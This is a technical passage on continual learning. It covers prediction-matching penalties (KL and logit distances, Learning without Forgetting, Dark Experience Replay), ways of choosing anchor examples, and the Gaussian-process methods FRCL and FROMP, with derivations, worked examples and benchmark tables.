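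The new approximation also did better than EWC in a test outside continual learning. Dhawan and colleagues estimated how much the loss on a training example would change if the network had trained without it, which requires holding the predictions on all other examples fixed. Across five regression datasets, the rank correlation between the estimates and directly calculated values was 0.30 to 0.70 for EWC and 0.83 to 0.99 for deterministic BGLN.

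The memory saved depends on the size of the inputs. CIFAR images have 3,072 numbers each, so their covariance matrix has about 9.4 million entries. That takes as much memory as 3,072 images, whereas the methods with stored examples kept 200 images per task. Some of those methods also store a large matrix of similarities between examples. Even so, by Dhawan and colleagues' own count, LAFTR needs 44% more memory than those methods with 3,000 input dimensions, ten classes and 200 stored examples. With 1,000 dimensions, it needs 66% less. Keeping only the variance of each input dimension reduces the memory needed to that of two images per task. On permuted MNIST, this left the stochastic version's accuracy unchanged at 96.4% and lowered the deterministic version's from 96.0% to 95.0%.

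## Penalising changes in predictions directly, and at which inputs

The weight penalties in the previous section estimate how much the old predictions will change. A direct function-space penalty measures the change at the anchor inputs instead. It needs no Taylor expansion, so the measurement stays correct however far the weights move. But predictions at other inputs can still change.

### One training step

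Suppose training on task A has finished and the network is now learning task B. One step with the penalty goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of B's examples and compute the gradient of the ordinary loss L_B.
2. Draw a batch of anchor inputs and run them through the current network to get p_new for each.
3. Get p_old for the same inputs, either from storage or by running them through a frozen copy of the old network.
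4. Compute the divergence between p_old and p_new, backpropagate it to the weights, and multiply the result by λ.
5. Add this to the gradient from B and update the weights.

Storing the old outputs takes one number per class for each anchor. A frozen copy of the old network takes as much memory as the network itself and requires an extra forward pass per step, but it can compute old predictions at any input, including inputs that were not available during training on A.

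The gradient of KL(old‖new) has a simple form. The old probabilities are constants, so only −Σ_o p_old(o) log p_new(o) depends on the weights. The softmax gives log p_new(o) = z_o − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is 1 − p_new(k) if o = k and −p_new(k) otherwise. Averaging under p_old leaves

```
∂KL(old‖new) / ∂z_k = p_new(k) − p_old(k)
gradient of the full loss = ∇L_B + (λ/M) Σ_m J(x_m)ᵀ (p_new − p_old)
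```

where J(x_m) is the Jacobian of the logits at anchor x_m. When training on B begins, p_new equals p_old and the penalty's gradient is zero. It has no effect on the first step and grows as the predictions drift.

Suppose a two-class network used to give the first class a probability of 0.8 at some anchor and now gives it 0.6. Then KL(old‖new) = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092 nats. The gradient is −0.2 for the first logit and +0.2 for the second, so gradient descent raises the first and lowers the second until the probabilities are back at 0.8 and 0.2. Replay would use the true label instead of the old probabilities. If the first class is correct, the targets would be 1 and 0, so the gradient for the first logit would be −0.4 and would reach zero only when the network was certain. This difference matters most when the model fits its data poorly.

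### Which distance to use

Several other distances are in use, many of them from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Distillation usually divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.91 and 0.09, so unlikely classes have more influence on the divergence. Multiplying the divergence by T² keeps the gradient from shrinking as T rises.

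The table below compares the distances for a two-class network. Each entry is the gradient with respect to the first logit when the probability of the first class has moved from an old value to a new one. For the logit distance, the two logits sum to zero.

| Distance | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.99 → 0.999 | 0.99 → 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | −0.20 | 0.009 | −0.99 |
| KL(old‖new), T = 2, times T² | −0.23 | 0.12 | −1.76 |
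| KL(new‖old) | −0.24 | 0.002 | −0.011 |
| Squared distance between probabilities | −0.19 | 0.00004 | −0.004 |
| Squared distance between logits | −0.98 | 2.31 | −11.5 |

For the moderate change in the first column, all the distances except the logit distance give similar gradients. In the last column, the network has gone from confidently right to confidently wrong. KL(new‖old) and the distance between probabilities then give almost no correction, because the softmax is nearly flat at extreme probabilities, while KL(old‖new) still gives nearly its largest possible gradient. In the middle column, the prediction only becomes a little more confident, which is harmless. Logit matching still opposes this change strongly, which leaves the network less freedom to learn B.

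Temperature interpolates between these behaviours. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, proved that as T grows, the scaled KL divergence approaches the squared distance between logits, except that it doesn't penalise adding the same constant to every logit. As T approaches zero, all that matters is whether the two networks agree on the top class. They trained small networks to imitate a larger one on CIFAR-100. One small network reached 72.7% accuracy from the labels alone, 72.9% with T = 1, 74.9% with T = 5 and 75.5% with logit matching. When some labels were wrong, KL with a low temperature worked better than logit matching. These experiments were about compressing a network, so the ranking may not carry over to preventing forgetting.

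Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, compared how well four distances between old and new predictions prevent forgetting. These were the absolute difference, the squared difference, the cross-entropy and the cross-entropy at T = 2 (cross-entropy differs from KL(old‖new) only by a constant). Cross-entropy at T = 2 did slightly better than the others, and they concluded that the choice of distance is not crucial. But their networks had a separate output layer for each task and mostly forgot little, so predictions seldom changed as much as in the last column of the table.

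The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. KL(old‖new) is large when the new network gives low probability to outputs that were likely under the old one. KL(new‖old) is large when the new network puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the old one. If the network can reproduce the old distribution exactly, both divergences have the same minimum, and the order affects only the path training takes to it.

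*LEAF-OPD* (2026) tested both orders of the KL divergence for unlearning, which means removing chosen facts from a language model while keeping the rest. The model learns to match a frozen copy of itself whose prompt tells it to refuse. The order made almost no difference when the frozen copy had first been given a little extra training to follow that instruction reliably. Without that training, the frozen copy gave a clear signal only on the first few words of an answer. KL(old‖new), which averages under the frozen copy, then left an overlap of 0.04 with the text to be forgotten, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the other order.

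The order of the two distributions in the divergence can also matter if the model cannot represent everything it has to retain. In a toy example from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a distribution with a single peak was moved towards a new target. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak when the divergence was averaged under the target, and 0.70 with the opposite order. When the model could have several peaks, the opposite order lost less. The divergence measured distance to the new task's target, not to old predictions, so the example applies to penalties on changes in predictions only by analogy.

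### Weight distance and function distance in practice

Benjamin and colleagues checked whether moving the weights a given distance changes the function by a predictable amount. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the Euclidean distance between weight vectors and the average distance between softmax outputs. They measured both distances between successive updates, between successive epochs (passes through the data), and from the starting point.

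The distance between two networks' weights had no consistent relation to the distance between their functions. Early in training, a given change in the weights went with a larger change in the function than it did later. The ratio of function change to weight change then fell, and it levelled off at about the time the test error stopped improving. Between successive epochs, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training. In another experiment, three networks started from different random weights and were trained on the same 5,000 images. Their weights started far apart and moved further apart, but their functions started out nearly the same and at first changed in nearly the same way.

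These results are evidence against a penalty that treats all weights alike. They are weaker evidence against EWC, because the measured weight distance did not use the Fisher information. They also come from a single task, so they do not show whether the ratio, which has settled by the end of training on A, stays settled when continual learning changes the data.

A few hundred examples were usually enough to estimate function distance to within a few per cent, although estimating the distance between epochs took nearly 1,000.

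Benjamin and colleagues then used the distance as a penalty on permuted MNIST, with a network of two hidden layers of 400 units and eight tasks of ten epochs each. The anchors were 1,024 earlier images, stored with the network's predictions at the end of training on the task they came from. They compared accuracy on the first task as the others followed:

- Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser lost the first task almost completely.
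- Replay of the same 1,024 images, with one extra step on them every ten updates, did worse than the penalty. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the stored images.
- EWC also did worse than the penalty.
- Synaptic Intelligence, a weight penalty that scores each weight by how much it has contributed to lowering the loss, did better than the penalty.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the penalty, because Benjamin and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength but used the published settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence. The test also covers only one benchmark, a fairly easy one.

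They also applied the idea within a single task, penalising the change in outputs between one update and the next. Replacing the Euclidean distance with the KL divergence, and approximating that divergence by its second-order expansion, gives the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information. Their method improved on plain gradient descent for a recurrent network that read digits one pixel at a time, but on CIFAR-10 it did not improve the final result at the same learning rate.

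### Dark Experience Replay: storing outputs during training

The Benjamin penalty records its targets when a task ends, so it needs to know where one task stops and the next begins. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, removed this requirement. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), saves the logits of examples while training is still going on. It chooses examples by reservoir sampling. Once a buffer of M examples is full, the n-th example to arrive enters with probability M/n and replaces a random one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the method never needs to know how long the stream will be. The loss is

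```
L(θ) = L_current(θ) + α · average over the buffer of ‖z_stored − z_θ(x)‖²
```

Here z_θ(x) is the current logit vector and α has the same role as λ. Buzzega and colleagues started from KL(old‖new) and switched to logits because the softmax discards information. Logits saved just after a sudden change in the data may still reflect the previous task, so a variant, DER++, adds an ordinary loss on the true labels of the stored examples.

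They tested many methods with the same networks and training schedules. The table gives final accuracy (per cent) for the class-incremental version of Split CIFAR-10 and for a sequence of 20 permuted MNIST tasks, with three buffer sizes:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-10, 5,120 | MNIST, 200 | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with labels | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 72.4 | 80.6 | 89.9 |
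| Benjamin penalty | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.7 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 91.7 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 92.3 |

Without protection against forgetting, accuracy was 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on permuted MNIST. An online version of EWC reached 19.5% and 75.8%, and Synaptic Intelligence reached 19.5% and 65.9%.

On permuted MNIST, the Benjamin penalty again beat replay of the same number of examples. Unlike in the original test, it also beat Synaptic Intelligence, so that ranking depends on the set-up. On CIFAR-10 it did much worse than replay, and with the largest buffer it did no better than no protection. The flat softmax may be a cause. In the class-incremental setting, training on new classes quickly makes the network assign old images to them with high probability, and a distance between probabilities then has almost no gradient.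 This does not explain why a larger buffer made the result worse.

DER differs from the Benjamin penalty both in matching logits and in saving them during training, so the comparison does not isolate either change. Buzzega and colleagues found that adding noise to the final weights raised the loss less with DER than with replay or the Benjamin penalty. With DER, the network's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than with the other two methods. When they trained a new network on each method's buffer alone, DER's buffer gave the highest accuracy, which suggests that stored logits carry more information about the old data than labels do.

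DER's advantage over replay is largest when the buffer is small and the network must choose among all classes. With 5,120 examples, it shrinks to about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. In the task-incremental version, replay and DER were about level with 200 examples (91.2% and 91.4%), and replay was ahead with 5,120 (97.0% and 95.4%).

### Choosing among past examples

The simplest anchors are random past examples. A few hundred of them estimate the function distance between two fixed networks well, but a set that small may not be enough to control the distance during training. Training lowers the penalty at the anchors specifically, so the network's predictions can come to match the old ones there while drifting elsewhere, and the anchors then underestimate the total change.

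A better-chosen set might represent the old task with fewer examples. The Gaussian-process methods in the next section choose memorable examples or inducing points. Simpler methods rank examples by the network's uncertainty, but published advice conflicts on whether to keep the clearest examples of each class or the ones near the decision boundary.

Serra, Werner and Buettner (2024), in *How to Leverage Predictive Uncertainty Estimates for Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested both on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, with each example seen only once. They kept the number of stored examples per class balanced and used six uncertainty scores. For each score they kept either the most uncertain examples, the least uncertain, or a spread from one extreme to the other. The table shows final accuracy (per cent) for two of the scores:

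| Stored examples | Buffer of 500 | Buffer of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, no uncertainty score | 26.4 | 36.5 |
| Entropy, most uncertain | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Entropy, least uncertain | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Bregman Information, most uncertain | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| Bregman Information, least uncertain | 34.1 | 40.4 |

For all six scores, keeping the least uncertain examples gave better accuracy than keeping the most uncertain, and it usually beat plain replay too. Serra and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain images are often outliers, such as birds photographed from an odd angle, which teach the network little about the class. Each result comes from three runs, with standard deviations of up to six points, so the differences between scores are less reliable than the difference between keeping certain and uncertain examples.

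Entropy measures how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread. Bregman Information instead measures how much the logits vary when the input is slightly altered, for example by cropping. For P altered copies with logit vectors z_i it is

```
BI(x) = (1/P) Σ_i LSE(z_i) − LSE( (1/P) Σ_i z_i ),   where LSE(z) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)
```

If two copies of an image give logits (2, 0) and (0, 2), the first term is 2.13 and the second is 1.69, so the score is 0.43. If both copies give (2, 0), the score is zero. An ambiguous image in a well-sampled region can have high entropy and low Bregman Information, because the network gives similarly uncertain predictions for every copy. Serra and colleagues treat the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Using it reduced forgetting more than using the other scores in most of their tests, but it did not always raise accuracy. With 40 stored images from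 a data set of blood cells, accuracy was 58.1% with the score and 58.8% with plain replay.

All these experiments replayed stored examples with their true labels. The same examples may not be best for matching predictions, because a penalty on predictions can use the full set of probabilities for an ambiguous example rather than only its label.

### Generated inputs

Generated anchors avoid storing past data, and they need no labels because the old network supplies the targets. Robins showed in 1995 that random patterns can work on simple problems and called the method pseudorehearsal. Van de Ven and colleagues note that for more complex problems the anchors have to resemble the earlier inputs. Dhawan and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs from a stored mean and covariance, which brings the anchors closer to the earlier inputs.

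A more ambitious approach is to train a second network to generate inputs like those of the old task. This is called generative replay, but van de Ven and colleagues point out that it is a function-space penalty if the old network labels the generated inputs. The method's quality depends on the generator, which is hard to train well on complex data and can itself forget when trained on tasks in sequence. Generating internal features instead of raw inputs can help, but the network then needs some earlier training.

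### The new task's own inputs

Learning without Forgetting (Li and Hoiem, 2016) uses the new task's inputs as anchors, so it needs neither old data nor a generator. Before training on B, it records the old network's outputs for each of B's images. It then adds a new output layer, trains that layer alone for a while, and finally trains the whole network on both B's labels and the recorded outputs. Each image passes through the shared layers only once for both losses, so training is only slightly slower than without the penalty.

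Li and Hoiem started from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on either ImageNet (a thousand object classes) or Places365 (365 kinds of scene). They then added a new task and measured accuracy on the original one. The new tasks were recognising objects in everyday photographs (VOC), telling bird species apart (CUB), and MNIST. Accuracy on the original task (per cent) was as follows:

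| Original → new task | Before | After, no penalty | After, Learning without Forgetting | After, joint training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet → CUB | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Places365 → CUB | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

The penalty prevented between half and two-thirds of the loss in old-task accuracy when both tasks used natural photographs, but only about a quarter when the new task was handwritten digits. Joint training on ImageNet and MNIST lost almost no accuracy, so the two tasks do not conflict. The penalty worked poorly there because holding the old outputs fixed on digits does little to constrain the outputs on photographs. Forgetting under the penalty can also be worse in larger networks. With VGG, a deeper network, adding CUB lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to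 60.6%, while joint training kept it at 68.6%.

The penalty often improved accuracy on the new task too. A network first trained on ImageNet reached 57.7% on CUB with the penalty and 57.0% without it. Li and Hoiem also tried penalising squared changes to the weights instead, counting every weight equally, and this gave a worse trade-off between old and new tasks.

Similar images across tasks are not enough if the network must also work out which task an input comes from. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues found that Learning without Forgetting reached 19.6% accuracy, the same as no protection. On class-incremental Split MNIST it also reached 19.6%. The penalty can keep the old classes' logits in the right order, but because the new task's images contain no examples of the old classes, nothing stops the new classes' logits from becoming the largest on old images.

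Storing old inputs largely prevents this failure. Hidekel and Raviv used the same kind of penalty with 50 stored inputs as anchors and reached 80.3% accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST. The set-ups differ, but unprotected training gave almost the same accuracy in both (19.6% and 19.7%), so the anchors probably account for most of the gap between the two results.

Later versions changed the method little. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) extended it to any number of tasks by adding one distillation term per old output layer, with T = 2 and the same weight as the loss on the new task. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) still uses T = 2 and compares outputs only for classes the network has already trained on.

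### How many anchors are needed

The formula for forgetting from the first section, Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B, helps to answer this. J_A and J_B are the Jacobians on the two tasks' inputs at the end of training on A, and r_B is the residual on B at that point. K_AB = J_A J_Bᵀ measures how much the two tasks' outputs depend on the same weights, and K_BB = J_B J_Bᵀ does the same for B's own inputs. Here λ is the strength of a penalty on squared changes to the weights, not of a function-space penalty.

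The derivation treats the network as linear in its weights, so a weight change δ changes B's outputs by J_B δ. Training on B minimises ½‖J_B δ + r_B‖² + (λ/2)‖δ‖². The solution is δ = −J_Bᵀ(K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B, and multiplying it by J_A gives the change in A's outputs. Suppose each task has one input and one output, with K_AB = 0.5, K_BB = 1, λ = 0 and r_B = −2. The label on B is 2 above the prediction, so training raises the output on B by 2. The output on A changes by −0.5 × 1 × (−2) = 1. With λ = 1, the output on B would rise by 1 and the output on A by 0.5.

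If only the last layer is trained, to convergence and with a squared-error loss, the formula gives the exact direction and size of the change, because the model is linear in the trained weights. Hidekel and Raviv expect the formula to be less accurate when all layers of a deep network are trained, when the loss is cross-entropy, and over long sequences of tasks. They also tested a way to predict how much a new task will damage an old one with less computation, using only the overall magnitude of K_AB. Across pairs of tasks, the rank correlation between this prediction and the amount of forgetting was 0.88 on Split MNIST but only 0.36 on Split CIFAR-10. The prediction leaves out K_BB and r_B, so these correlations do not measure the accuracy of the full formula.

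Forgetting was also concentrated in a few directions. On Split MNIST, the network's outputs for ten classes on 50 old inputs form a vector of 500 numbers. Hidekel and Raviv expressed the change in this vector in terms of the eigenvectors of K_AA, the matrix that relates A's inputs to one another. Four of the 500 directions accounted for 90% of the change's squared length. When they replaced r_B in the formula with random numbers of the same overall size, it took 217 directions to reach 90%. The concentration therefore depends on the particular new task, not just on K_AA.

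If forgetting happens along only a few directions, a few anchors can in principle prevent most of it. In a linear model, if the Jacobian at an old input is a weighted sum of the Jacobians at the anchors, the change in output there is the same weighted sum of the changes at the anchors. It is therefore zero if the outputs at the anchors do not change. The number of anchors needed depends on the number of independent directions, not the number of old examples. For a frozen network with C outputs, Hidekel and Raviv estimate the number of directions as C times k_G, where k_G counts the dominant directions among the old inputs' feature vectors. They measured k_G between 1 and 5. Each anchor fixes C outputs, so about k_G well-chosen anchors would cover the dominant directions.

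In practice, networks needed many more. Hidekel and Raviv compared a KL penalty on all outputs with one that penalised only the 50 most vulnerable directions. Accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST (per cent) was as follows:

| Stored inputs | KL on all outputs | 50 directions only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.1 | 71.8 |
| 50 | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| 100 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| 200 | 92.4 | 88.3 |

Concentrating the penalty helped when anchors were scarce, but the broad penalty was better with 200 anchors, so the directions outside the top 50 also matter for accuracy. The vulnerable directions also move during training. After four further tasks, they had turned by an average of 26 degrees on Split MNIST and 34 degrees on Split CIFAR-10. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, accuracy was only 29.0% with the broad penalty and 32.0% with the concentrated one, against 17.5%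 without protection.

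## Gaussian-process methods that weight remembered predictions by uncertainty

The penalties in the previous section compare old and new predictions one anchor at a time and give every anchor the same weight. But the old data may constrain the prediction tightly at one input and barely at another, and predictions at similar inputs tend to move together. A Gaussian process can represent both facts. It is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is completely specified by a mean function and a kernel κ(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The variance κ(x, x) measures epistemic uncertainty, since it shrinks as data accumulate near x.

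### From a trained network to a Gaussian process

Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, convert a trained network in three steps:

1. Apply the Laplace approximation, as in the derivation of EWC, to get a Gaussian over the weights centred on θ_A. Its covariance Σ satisfies Σ⁻¹ = Σ_i J(x_i)ᵀ Λ_i J(x_i) + δI, with a sum over all training examples. Here Λ_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output at example i, and δ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on squared weights.
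2. Find a linear model with the same posterior. Linear regression on the features J(x) has exactly this Gaussian as its posterior if example i has noise variance 1/Λ_i and a suitably adjusted target.
3. Switch from weights to functions. If the weights are Gaussian, the values of a function that is linear in them are jointly Gaussian too, which makes the function a Gaussian process.

For regression, the result is

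```
mean:    m(x) = f(x)
kernel:  κ(x, x′) = J(x) Σ J(x′)ᵀ
```

where f(x) is the output of the trained network. The mean therefore costs nothing extra, and the kernel needs only Jacobians and Σ. For squared error with unit noise Λ is 1, and for two classes it is p(1−p). In both cases, Σ⁻¹ is the Fisher information multiplied by the number of examples, plus δI, so the kernel uses the same information as EWC but expresses it as uncertainty about predictions.

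In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose task A is the single input (1, 1), with unit noise and δ = 1. Before training, the kernel gives the output a variance of 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). After training, Σ⁻¹ has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The variance falls to 0.67 at (1, 1) but stays at 2 at (1, −1), because the example from A carries no information about w₁ − w₂.

The conversion is exact for this model because it is linear. For a nonlinear network, the formula for Σ⁻¹ omits a part of the curvature proportional to the residuals. Khan and colleagues note that the omission is harmless when the residuals are near zero. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, showed that the omission amounts to replacing the network with its linearisation around θ_A. They argue that predictions should therefore also come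 from the linearised model, and found that this largely removes the underfitting that the Laplace approximation otherwise causes.

### FRCL: a Gaussian process on the last layer

*Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) introduces FRCL, a method that uses a simpler Gaussian process in which only the last layer's weights are random. All tasks share the earlier layers, which have weights θ and map an input x to a feature vector φ(x; θ). Each task has its own output weights w, with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance σ_w². The output wᵀφ(x; θ) is then a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel σ_w² φ(x; θ)ᵀφ(x′; θ).

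While the network learns a task, FRCL fits a Gaussian q(w) over that task's output weights and trains θ in the usual way. At the end of the task, it selects a few training inputs as inducing inputs. q(w) determines a Gaussian q(u) over the function values u at these inputs, and FRCL stores its mean and covariance. It then discards the rest of the task's data. With 200 inducing inputs, ten classes and 100 features, the stored Gaussians take about 200,000 numbers per task, which is more than the 156,800 pixels of 200 MNIST images.

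When the network learns task B, it maximises

```
Σ_j E[log p(y_j | wᵀφ(x_j; θ))] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − Σ_old tasks KL(q(u) ‖ p_θ(u))
```

The first two terms, with the expectation taken over q(w), encourage a good fit to task B and keep q(w) close to its prior. The last term protects the old tasks by comparing the stored q(u) with p_θ(u), the distribution of the same function values under the current features and output weights drawn from the prior. A full objective for both tasks would also include the fit to A's labels, but at the inducing inputs this fit depends only on q(u), which no longer changes, so it is a constant and can be omitted.

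Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, criticise this last term because it does not pull the new predictions towards the old ones. Suppose one inducing input z has a stored mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1. The prior p_θ(u) has mean zero and variance K = σ_w²‖φ(z; θ)‖², so the divergence is smallest when K equals 2² + 0.1 = 4.1. The term therefore controls the length of the feature vector, and it would be the same if the stored mean were −2. With several inducing inputs, it pulls the kernel matrix towards the stored second moments of u.

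The criticism is correct about the penalty but leaves out how FRCL predicts. Instead of storing the old output weights, FRCL recomputes their mean from the stored values as μ_uᵀK_Z⁻¹Φ_Z, where μ_u is the stored mean, Φ_Z holds the current features of the inducing inputs and K_Z is their kernel matrix (with σ_w = 1). If K_Z is invertible, the predicted mean at the inducing inputs equals μ_u however much θ has changed. Forgetting can still occur at other inputs, where the prediction depends on how their features relate to those of the inducing inputs. Titsias and colleagues present this automatic adjustment of the output weights as the main advantage over weight penalties, under which stored output weights become obsolete once the features change.

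To choose inducing inputs, FRCL minimises the total variance that would remain at the task's training inputs if the function values at the inducing inputs were known:

```
T(Z) = tr(K_X − K_XZ K_Z⁻¹ K_ZX)
```

K_X is the kernel matrix of all the training inputs, and K_XZ and K_ZX contain the kernel values between the training inputs and the inducing inputs. A training input adds nothing to the criterion if its features are a weighted sum of the inducing inputs' features, so the criterion favours a varied set of inducing inputs. The search starts from a random set and tries swapping individual members. On permuted MNIST with ten inducing inputs, the search consistently picked one image of each digit, although it uses no labels.

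Titsias and colleagues compared FRCL with replay of equally many labelled examples. The third benchmark was Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with one alphabet per task. Each task had its own output weights. Accuracy (per cent) was as follows, with the number of stored examples per task, or per character for Omniglot, in the column headings:

| Method | Permuted MNIST, 10 | Permuted MNIST, 200 | Split MNIST, 2 | Split MNIST, 40 | Omniglot, 1 | Omniglot, 3 |
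|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with labels | 48.6 | 82.3 | – | 95.8 | 42.7 | 65.3 |
| FRCL, random inputs | 48.2 | 94.2 | 59.8 | 97.1 | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| FRCL, chosen inputs | 61.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

Choosing the inputs helped a lot when there were very few and made almost no difference otherwise. Storing a distribution over function values did better than replay, except on permuted MNIST with ten random inputs, where the two were level. On Omniglot with a convolutional network, EWC reached 67.3%, Learning without Forgetting 62.1% and a separate network for each alphabet 88.3%. With a fully connected network, FRCL reached only 48.8% to 53.9%, little better than the 49.2% to 51.6% of variational continual learning (VCL), which learns a Gaussian distribution over all the weights.

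### Detecting a new task from the uncertainty

Most of the methods so far need to know when one task ends and the next begins. FRCL can infer when the task changes, because the predictions of a Gaussian process return to the prior far from the data. Titsias and colleagues score each input in a new mini-batch by the KL divergence between the current predictive distribution of the function value and its prior, averaged over both directions. The score is large for familiar inputs and near zero for unfamiliar ones. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, an input with predicted mean 2 and variance 0.1 scores 13, while one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.9 scores 0.008. Welch's t-test then checks whether the scores have dropped since the previous mini-batch.

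At one threshold, the test found every task change on Split MNIST with no false alarms. On permuted MNIST, 95% of its alarms were correct and it found 94% of the changes. On Omniglot, these figures were 71% and 75%, which Titsias and colleagues attribute to smaller mini-batches. They add that the method cannot work if tasks blend into each other, or if the inputs stay the same and only the labels change.

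Pan and colleagues used a variant that needs no variances. It measures how far the current network's predictions on a new mini-batch differ from those of the network saved before the current task. The two networks disagree on data from the current task, because only the current network has trained on it, but their predictions are more alike on data from a new task. Over ten permuted MNIST tasks, this method detected every task change without a mistake for a wide range of thresholds.

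### FROMP: memorable examples and a weighted penalty

Pan and colleagues' method, functional regularisation of memorable past (FROMP), uses the Gaussian process from the three-step conversion, so its kernel covers the weights of all layers. They argue that this matters most early on, when all the weights are changing. In a small network on toy data, they found high uncertainty about the weights in every layer, especially during the first few tasks. This shows that a last-layer kernel misses some of the uncertainty, but they did not test how much this reduces accuracy.

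FROMP's anchors are the training examples with the largest Λ, which Pan and colleagues call memorable. These examples are chosen because, in the linear model in step 2, an example with a larger Λ has less noise and so more influence on the solution. For two classes, Λ is p(1−p), so the anchors are the examples the network classifies least confidently, usually near the decision boundary. With more classes, the ranking uses the sum of p_k(1−p_k) over the classes. The ranking takes a single forward pass through the data, whereas FRCL has to search over sets of inputs.

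Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, give a further argument for keeping the examples with the largest Λ. If a penalty matches predictions at only some of the past inputs, the gradient it misses is approximately a sum over the omitted examples, each multiplied by its Λ. This choice therefore tends to reduce the error. But the ranking ignores how strongly each example's output responds to the weights, which affects the error too. It also ignores duplication, so it can select several nearly identical images, which FRCL's criterion avoids.

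Serra and colleagues found that replay works better with the opposite ranking. The two results may be compatible, because replay pushes an ambiguous image towards its one true label, while FROMP only trains the network to remain as uncertain about it as before. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) uses an anchor penalty similar to FROMP's, but it does not use uncertainty to choose its anchors and instead takes them from the interior of a region with a learned boundary.

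The derivation of the penalty starts, like that of EWC, from Bayes' rule, with the posterior from the old tasks as the prior for the new one. Pan and colleagues replace this prior over weights with the Gaussian process evaluated at the memorable examples. If m_old and K_old are the old mean vector and kernel matrix there, and m_new and K_new are the current ones, the penalty is

```
½ [ tr(K_old⁻¹ K_new) + (m_new − m_old)ᵀ K_old⁻¹ (m_new − m_old) ]
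```

Minimising this for a large network is expensive, so FROMP makes five approximations:

1. It computes m_old and K_old from the mean of the old distribution over weights, instead of from a random sample.
2. It ignores the derivative of K_new, on the assumption that the Jacobians do not change much. The trace then has no effect on training.
3. It sets the covariances between examples from different tasks to zero, so that each task has its own smaller matrix.
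4. It uses the mean of the new weight distribution during training, again instead of samples.
5. It keeps only the diagonal of Σ⁻¹.

What remains is an ordinary loss on the network's weights, which the Adam optimiser can minimise:

```
L(θ) = N · (mean loss on B) + (τ/2) Σ_s (m_new,s − m_old,s)ᵀ K_s⁻¹ (m_new,s − m_old,s)
```

N is the number of examples in task B, s indexes the old tasks, and τ sets the strength of the regularisation. FROMP recomputes m_old and K_s from the latest network at the start of each task. It therefore does not preserve the predictions the network made when each old task ended, and small errors can accumulate.

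At each training step, FROMP computes the Jacobians at all memorable examples, which takes time proportional to MPt for M examples per task, P weights and t tasks. Once per task, it also inverts the kernel matrices (in time proportional to M³t), passes through the data to update the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, and runs a forward pass to select the memorable examples. With more than two classes, FROMP uses a separate Gaussian process for each class, so the number of matrices to invert grows with the number of classes.

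The fifth approximation discards the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, as EWC does. In the two-weight model, this leaves 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the variance becomes 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The correct values are 0.67 and 2, so the approximation removes the difference between a well-determined prediction and an undetermined one. Some of the covariance between examples remains, because it also depends on the Jacobians.

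### What the inverse kernel does

Suppose the old network's predictions on two memorable examples are uncorrelated, with variances 0.04 and 1. With τ = 1, changing the first prediction by 0.2 adds a penalty of ½ × 0.2²/0.04 = 0.5, while the same change to the second adds 0.02. The more uncertain prediction can therefore move five times as far for the same penalty. If the identity matrix replaced K⁻¹, both changes would add 0.02.

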